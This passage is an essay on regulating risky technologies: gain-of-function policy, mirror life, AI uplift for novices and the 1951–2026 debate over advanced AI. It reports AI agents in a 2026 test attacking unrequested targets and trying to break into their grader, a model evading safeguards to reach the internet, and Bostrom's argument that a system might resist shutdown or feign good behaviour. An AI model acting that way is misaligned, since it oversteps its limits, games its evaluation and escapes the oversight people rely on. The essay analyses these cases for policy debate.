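By then COVID-19 had turned a dispute among specialists into a political one. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, perhaps after researchers had altered it, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Nobody has settled the question. The case for regulation never depended entirely on the answer, because a natural origin would not make laboratories safer. But the suspicion that research had started a pandemic gave politicians a much stronger motive to restrict such research.

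In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a new policy. The order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a report carried by the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bars agencies from funding research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include helping a pathogen spread, resist treatment or evade immunity, and bringing back an extinct one. The policy covers all biological agents, whereas earlier rules concentrated on particular pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic. A single independent body will review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work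 can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

Even Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the new ones might be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. The suspended projects give her claim some support, because they included work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the review of borderline cases because no one could list in advance everything biologists might try.

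The policy gives no number for "substantial risk", so reviewers have a lot of discretion. Two experts who disagreed by a factor of 40 million about one laboratory could easily disagree about which risks are substantial. An applicant who faces a five-year exclusion will probably avoid anything doubtful, and if so, the ban will also stop some safe and useful experiments.

The policy also applies only to institutions that take federal money, though they must report privately funded work of this kind too. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, noted on 17 November that stopping all such work in the United States would still require legislation. Agencies had until that day to give research institutions detailed guidance, and the suspensions of 2025 continue until the guidance and the review body are in place. The NIH also plans to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar. Its *Request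 for Comment* (2026) proposes covering all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk research.

### Mirror life

A footnote to the July policy extends the ban to mirror organisms, which nobody has made yet. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

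In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. Several had once regarded it as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably could not attack it either. The scientists wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans" (quoted in Boing Boing, *Here's a great new thing to worry about*, 2024).

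A mirror bacterium would also have disadvantages. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that it would find fewer usable nutrients, though the 38 scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might still thrive. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the news site KZ24, reports that British government advisers have noted that its reversed molecules might hinder it from infecting ordinary cells. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so both the fears and the doubts rest on inference from ordinary biology.

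Evidence about the risks of mirror life may stay scarce. In the 1970s biologists tested their worst fear about recombinant DNA by feeding altered bacteria to mice, but an equivalent test for mirror life would require someone to create the organism first. Researchers can safely study how immune cells react to single mirror molecules, which would answer only part of the question. There will also be no record of small accidents to learn from.

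Society would currently lose little by giving up mirror life. Most of the proposed medical uses need mirror molecules, not living mirror cells, and no company or patient depends on the cells. Even a one-in-10,000 chance that creating mirror cells would kill 1% of humanity amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. The case for precaution is stronger for mirror life than it was for golden rice, where delay might leave children without vitamin A.

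The technology is also at the stage when Collingridge thought control was easiest. The 2024 authors thought mirror organisms were at least a decade away and would need heavy investment. One of them, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, said they were "probably quite some ways" off, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. Some scientists oppose a ban at this stage. No government has passed a law against creating mirror organisms.

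Since the warning, scientists have discussed mirror life at the Asilomar anniversary meeting of 2025 and at a conference in Singapore in September 2026. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have called for international rules before the technology exists, according to PSM7's *Учені створюють нову форму життя, яка може загрожувати людству*. In July 2026 RAND, an American research institute, proposed a strategy for preventing anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. Other proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and refusing to fund work aimed at a living mirror cell. The American ban on federal funding is a step towards this, but one well-funded laboratory elsewhere could undermine it, as Joliot-Curie's laboratory undermined physicists' attempt to keep quiet about fission.

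### AI and the untrained

Nearly all the people in these disputes were trained scientists in well-equipped laboratories. A newer worry is that AI systems might let untrained people do some of the same work, so that more people could cause a disaster. The July policy restricts laboratory work that results from computer-aided design but leaves the computing itself mostly unrestricted. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will instead monitor the use of AI in biology.

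Much of the concern comes from written tests in which the best language models (systems such as chatbots that produce text) have outscored experts at planning experiments and finding faults in them. These tests do not show whether a beginner could follow the models' advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question with 153 novices. Some could use language models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was completing a series of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it did.

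If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. A simple calculation gives a 95% interval for AI's effect that runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. The trial therefore counts against the idea that these models turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

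The biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so repeating the trial with them could produce a different result. People often explain such results by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can pick up from written instructions, and better models might not help much if that were the only barrier.

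## The debate over advanced AI, 1951 to 2026

One worry is what untrained people might do with AI. Another is that machines might become more capable than people and escape human control. Mathematicians raised this second possibility soon after engineers built the first electronic computers. For decades nobody had a system to test it on, so both sides argued mostly from first principles.

### Early warnings

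In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme in Manchester, Turing (1951) imagined machines that learned from experience. They would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, the outcome that characters in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* destroy their machines to prevent. Turing also expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He did not explain why a machine would take control or suggest how to stop it.

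Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines could be dangerous even without ambitions of their own. He imagined a machine that learned military strategy by playing war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points. Because machines act quickly, people might not be able to intervene in time, so they had to be sure beforehand that they had given the machine the right purpose.

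Arthur Samuel, an engineer whose draughts program had learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. He said that a machine has no will, and that its conclusions follow entirely from its program and data. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but it doesn't address Wiener's concern about a war machine that follows its instructions exactly.

The British mathematician Irving John Good (1966) was more hopeful in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He began by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design a better machine, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good added that people would then need no further inventions, provided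 the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the paper to 1965.

His argument shows that improvement could continue, but not that it would speed up. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale of ability. If each later gain is 80% as large as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, the total gain never exceeds 50 points. If each is 120% as large, the total gain reaches about 260 points after ten rounds and grows without limit. Nobody in the 1960s could say which case was more realistic.

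Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried more that people would hand control to machines than that machines would take it. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not let computers make decisions that call for compassion or wisdom, even if computers became able to make them.

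In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He feared advanced robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines because they might copy themselves, and because small groups could make some of them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, replied that he had extrapolated the technology's progress but ignored how laws, institutions and public opinion would change its course.

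The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the most detailed version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, including a trivial one such as making paperclips. Whatever the goal, staying switched on and acquiring more resources would usually help the system achieve it, so it might resist people who tried to stop it. Bostrom also thought such a system might behave well while it was weak and change its behaviour once nobody could stop it.

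If that last point is right, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has dangerous goals, and that it would still pass a safety test 95% of the time if it did. A safe system always passes. Passing the test then lowers the chance that the system is dangerous only to about 9.5%. Critics answered that Bostrom had assumed a machine with a single fixed goal, and that engineers might never build anything like it. The language models that became popular a few years later learned by predicting text, and it is still unclear how far they have stable goals.

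### Three public appeals

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many more people joined the debate. Three well-known appeals followed. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, published the first in March 2023 and organised the third. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the second.

| Appeal | What it asked for | For how long |
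| --- | --- | --- |
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model | At least six months |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Not stated |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks | Until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |

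More than 30,000 people signed the March letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted companies to spend the pause writing shared safety rules that outside experts could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause. No leading company announced such a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. A company that paused alone would have lost ground to its rivals, and the signers had no way to make all the companies pause together.

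Some critics of the industry disliked the letter too. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, said the letter distracted people from existing harms, such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, another leading AI company, later gave a different objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently by themselves or deceive people much, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for technical research, but it applies less well to what the letter asked for, since companies could have written rules for audits before the models became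 dangerous.

The May statement was one sentence long and asked for no particular action, which made it easy to sign. Its signatories included Bengio, his fellow researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About a week later, the British government announced an international summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The statement may have helped bring about the summits and these commitments, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

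The 2025 appeal put the burden of proof on developers, as the stronger versions of the precautionary principle do. More than 100,000 people signed it, among them Hinton, Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. It raised the question of how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe without building it. Supporters can reply that superintelligence shouldn't be built if nobody knows how to show that it is safe. No government has adopted the ban, but Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed one in Congress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

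### The case for treating AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the fullest opposing case, *AI as Normal Technology*. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades and stayed under human control.

Their argument depends on separating the invention of a method from its use. Researchers may improve a model within months, but firms then have to build products around it, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, often with good reason. A program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's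 tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to notice failures and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone would put a system like Bostrom's paperclip maker in charge of something important, because it would first have to work acceptably in less important jobs. They also rejected the idea that safety depends entirely on giving a model the right goals. Companies can restrict what it can access, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other machinery.

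They applied similar reasoning to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, so they preferred defences that act after the email is written, such as email filters. They called this approach resilience. They preferred it to restricting powerful models to a few companies, because such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and leave society dependent on those companies.

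Scott Alexander, a blogger who had helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, answered that AI was already spreading unusually fast. Workers could use it without waiting for their employers to reorganise. AI companies could also adopt their own models at once, which mattered more because an intelligence explosion could happen inside one company while hospitals and factories were still deciding what to buy.

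In a joint article in late 2025, members of both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that an AI with such abilities would not be normal if it came soon. Both also wanted companies to report more about their systems. They still disagreed about how soon such an AI might arrive and how much power it would have.

Resilience also works better against some harms than others. Engineers can improve email filters after each wave of fraud, much as earlier engineers improved boilers after explosions. Resilience is less reassuring if the first serious failure could be too large to recover from.

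### Limits of current methods

Other sceptics doubt that current methods can produce very capable AI. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong approach because they learn mainly from text. A young child learns how objects fall and collide by watching them, and LeCun wants machines that build a similar model of the world and use it to plan.

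He has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes, because it produces one word (or part of a word) at a time. If each word had a 1% chance of making the answer wrong beyond repair, independently of the others, a 100-word answer would have a 37% chance of avoiding such an error, and a 1,000-word answer only a 0.004% chance. But the errors are not independent, and a model can correct many of them later in the answer.

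Recent results also count against the conclusion. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computing tasks. The model proposed a design, an automatic evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some designs were at least ten times more efficient than published ones. This repeated checking stops errors from accumulating, but it works only where a program can judge the answer, and few people could write such a program for a legal dispute or a medical diagnosis.

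LeCun considers fears of human extinction premature, and has compared them to worrying about the safety of jet airliners before anyone had invented the jet engine. He also argues that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such an urge, however, because a system might seek resources as a means to another goal.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of neural networks, argues that they fail unpredictably on cases unlike those they trained on. He signed the March 2023 letter and has called for strict regulation. People who doubt that AI will become very capable can still consider it dangerous, because an unreliable system can do a lot of damage if people trust it with important work.

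### Do the warnings serve the companies?

In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team, accused large companies of spreading fear of human extinction to get rules that would burden smaller rivals and developers who give their models away. There was some evidence that companies' lobbying differed from their public statements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress that May to license powerful AI models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its planned AI law.

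But some large AI companies have opposed strict rules, which would be surprising if such rules mostly helped them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic, which obtained changes to the bill, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The warnings also began long before there was an AI industry to protect, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

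The objection is stronger when it concerns who should make the decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such a slowdown would suit whichever company was ahead when it began. This commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else set the pace and check the results, but it does not show that the warnings are false, just as James Watt's interest in low-pressure engines did not make high-pressure steam safe.

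### From a dropped pledge to a slower pace

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Competitive pressure had already defeated the 2023 letter, and now it affected a company whose founders had been warning about AI for years.

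In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into real computer systems during an OpenAI security test. According to Amodei, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded them. The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Anthropic disclosed similar but less serious incidents of its own.

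The incident was evidence for both sides. The attack on the grading program resembles Wiener's machine that wins on points, and it happened before any product reached customers, so slow adoption offered no protection. But the agents got out because the barriers around them were inadequate, and better barriers are the sort of ordinary precaution that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This timeline is a guess based on how fast he thinks AI is improving, and a single incident provides little evidence for or against it. The warning can be useful even if his timing is wrong.

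Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

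On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which linked to the employees' letter. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: the July incident, and AI's growing role in building its own successors, which he said had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
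- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might forbid such agreements.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

The four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They agreed to a general aim but not to a number. Later that month, OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

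### Voluntary promises and a channel to China

President Trump opposed slowing AI development, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). But on 29 September he and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

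Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so a company could presumably choose a lenient auditor. It also does not limit how fast companies improve their models, which explains how Trump could sign it without changing his position.

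A few days earlier, after Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington, their governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses the term AI and the American one uses SI.

The channel could be useful if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power station by accident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that such a break-in was not deliberate. The investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who would answer the call. Trump and Xi planned to take the idea further at a summit on 18 and 19 November, where the US Treasury Secretary expected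 them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought anything like an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The proposals of 30 November

By the end of November, Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made safety laws more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic had also begun selling shares to the public, in the largest such offering in history.

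On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. The delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind.

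*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, and the government could stop a model that proved too dangerous. Companies would also have to meet safety standards before making their models more capable. Amodei wanted them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait, as an experiment.

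A waiting period of this kind has little effect until progress becomes very fast. If a company produces a new leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most about 16%. But if AI could otherwise design its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would limit it to fewer than 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. The rule would therefore have the most effect in the case Good described. The effect might be smaller in practice, because a company could keep using its previous model for research, and someone would have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier.

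Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said the limits could rise as safety measures improved. They argued that people might be unable to control even an AI with exactly the right goals if it was far beyond human understanding. Samuel's reply to Wiener does not answer this argument, because it already assumes that the machine does what its designers intended.

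According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 on average, its perplexity is about 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better. More precisely, for a text of N words,

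perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The measure is cheap and exact, and it tends to improve as models become more capable in other ways. But it is a strange basis for a comparison with people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time already predicted text better than people did, although they were much worse at most other things. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and would need those to say anything about how models compare with humans.

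OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, and said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, provided someone could check that every company followed them.

The critics most afraid of superintelligence thought the new proposals too weak. Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", citing the risk that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that it can be made safe. Casar answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can be built safely. Amodei says that Anthropic's good example pulls other companies towards better practices,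 and that this works best if Anthropic is in front. He admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he does not think its example is worth the extra speed.

Some people inside the companies had begun to question whether humans should stay in control. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea. Weizenbaum had warned about a similar choice fifty years earlier, although his program could do little more than turn statements into questions.

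## Do more powerful technologies bring more risk?

OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable AI may become assumes that danger rises with capability. French officials assumed much the same about steam pressure in the 1820s, as did the American advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb because nothing limited its explosive power. The cases give stronger evidence that more powerful technologies can cause worse disasters than that they cause disasters more often or enable more people to cause one.

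### What the cases show

| Technology | Measure of power | Worst event | Trend in accident rate | Who could cause harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam boilers | Pressure: about 10 pounds per square inch in the 18th century, up to 110 on American steamboats after 1852 | Steamboat *Sultana*, 1865: more than 1,100 deaths | Down about 90% per person-mile on the western rivers from 1825–38 to 1853–60 | Owners and operators |
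| Nuclear weapons | Yield: about 15 kilotons in 1945, 50 megatons in 1961 | Hiroshima, 1945: about 140,000 deaths within five months | Unknown, because officers hid many near misses | Nine governments |
| Power reactors | Heat output: 500 megawatts assumed in 1957, about 3,000 a decade or so later | Chernobyl, 1986: about 30 early deaths, and disputed estimates of later cancers | Probably down since 1979 | Plant owners and staff |
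| Altered microbes | No single measure | No confirmed outbreak | Unknown | Trained biologists with a laboratory |
| Advanced AI | Computation used in training | Break-ins of July 2026: no deaths | Too few disclosed incidents to tell | AI companies and perhaps their users |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of how more power can make the worst event worse. The largest bomb tested had more than 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and could have destroyed roughly 220 times the area. The link is weaker for boilers, because the number of deaths in an explosion depended at least as much on how many people were nearby as on the pressure. The steamboat *Sultana* had a legal capacity of 376 but was carrying more than 2,000 people, mostly soldiers just released from prison camps, when its boilers exploded.

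Accidents became rarer in the cases with reliable counts, which counts against the view that more powerful technologies fail more often. Perrow's theory links accidents to complexity, yet boilers and reactors both became safer as they became more complex. However, engineers gained experience as these technologies grew more powerful. The falling rates therefore show that engineers can more than make up for added danger, but not that the added power was harmless.

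The technologies to fear are both very destructive and easy to get, and how easy a technology will be to get can't be judged from its power alone. About eighty years after the first nuclear bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Any mill owner could get a steam boiler, but a burst boiler harmed only the people around it.

### Larger steps

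Castle Bravo seems to support the claim that ambitious steps are riskier, if ambition is measured by the novelty of the design rather than by expected yield. It was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, and predictions for the new design were badly wrong. Its expected yield was well below the roughly 10 megatons of the first American hydrogen bomb, so a rule based only on expected yield would have treated Bravo as the more cautious test.

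Reactor builders also took large steps, increasing heat output about sixfold before anyone had tested emergency cooling on a realistic scale. The cooling later proved better than assumed in the rules, and the three big accidents had other causes. Fukushima's reactors had been running for decades before the accident there. Large steps seem to have made safety predictions less reliable without directly causing the worst accidents. There are exceptions, such as the Trinity test, a huge step that went roughly as planned.

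### Arguments that danger grows with power

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that the danger is "intrinsic" to technological power, even without accidents, and not the fault of any particular invention. He observed that faster technology had done little to shorten large undertakings, because human habits and reaction times set their length. People had instead used the extra speed to act over larger areas. This caused tensions, which industry could for a long time relieve by spreading into new territory. By the 1950s technology was beginning to affect the whole Earth, so industry had no new territory left to spread into.

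Von Neumann thought bans on particular technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together. He thought governments could keep military science separate from open science for perhaps five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) replies that several years could be quite valuable if protective technologies arrived before dangerous ones. Narrow bans, such as the 1963 treaty on atmospheric nuclear tests, have also worked better than he expected. His argument about the size of the Earth has held up better than his forecasts, such as the suggestion that energy might be free within a few decades. The argument applies well to fallout and carbon dioxide, but not to technologies whose harm stays local.

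The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that technology's growing reach gives those who use it a greater duty to foresee its effects. In his view, older ethics dealt mainly with people who lived at the same time and fairly close together, but modern technology can harm people not yet born. Where humanity's survival was at stake, he wanted people to give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. This duty holds even if accidents are becoming rarer, but it gives no guidance when both acting and refusing to act might end in disaster.

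In *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that industry had become the source of the gravest dangers, many of which crossed borders and were hard even for rich people to escape. The Chernobyl disaster, which happened the same year, made the book famous. Beck's description fits radioactive fallout better than most industrial harm, which still mainly affects workers and people who live nearby.

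Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups, governments cannot reliably solve global problems, and a few people would cause a catastrophe even if it badly harmed them too. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation.

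Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would still get out. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had no way to know that bombs would need scarce materials. Bostrom regards his "vulnerable world hypothesis" as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

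If one ball in a thousand were black, a thousand independent draws would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. But the draws are not independent, and the colour of a ball can depend on what people have already drawn. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) notes that a germ which would devastate one population may hardly affect an immune one. He expects people to discover cheap, simple "recipes for ruin" one day, but admits that he doesn't argue for this in detail.

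Bostrom says that humanity has avoided a black ball so far because "we have just been lucky". History can't show whether he is right. Suppose a thousand worlds like ours each faced a 1% chance of extinction every year for 80 years. About 450 would survive, with the same record of no extinctions as worlds that had faced no danger. Some philosophers think survival is still modest evidence of safety, because safe worlds are more likely to survive. In any case, the "worst event" column of the table can only contain disasters that someone survived to record. This bias is smaller for a limited nuclear war, which many people would probably survive.

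### Safety from wealth and experience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that trying to prevent every danger in advance would make people less safe. Societies learn what is dangerous by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and a rule of "no trials without prior guarantees against error" would stop them from learning. Wealth also protects people by paying for strong buildings, hospitals and research. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake killed 63 people in northern California in 1989. One of about the same strength killed more than 100,000 in Haiti in 2010, by most estimates, although it struck closer to a large city.

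Boilers fit Wildavsky's account well, since inspectors and engineers learned from hundreds of explosions. Trial and error works less well when society might not recover from a single error. Wildavsky accepted that prevention makes sense for dangers that people can predict well, but this doesn't resolve the hardest case, an unpredictable danger from which society might not recover.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, objects to treating safety and progress as opposites. Air brakes made trains both safer and better. Drug trials delay new medicines, but he counts better trials as part of medical progress. He concedes that more powerful technology lets people do more damage, so they will have to foresee more dangers instead of waiting for accidents. This brings him quite close to Jonas, although Crawford rejects a general slowdown and wants any bans on research to be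 narrow or temporary. He also thinks foresight has limits, since nobody at first guessed that X-rays were harmful.

### A model of growth and extinction

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological growth usually lowers the total risk of extinction, even if it raises the risk for a while. Their hazard rate is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. Adding it up over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance that humanity never has such a catastrophe is

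S = e^(−X)

The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is above zero only if the hazard rate, summed over all future time, is finite, so the rate has to fall towards zero eventually. If technology stops advancing at a level that still carries some danger, catastrophe is certain in the long run.

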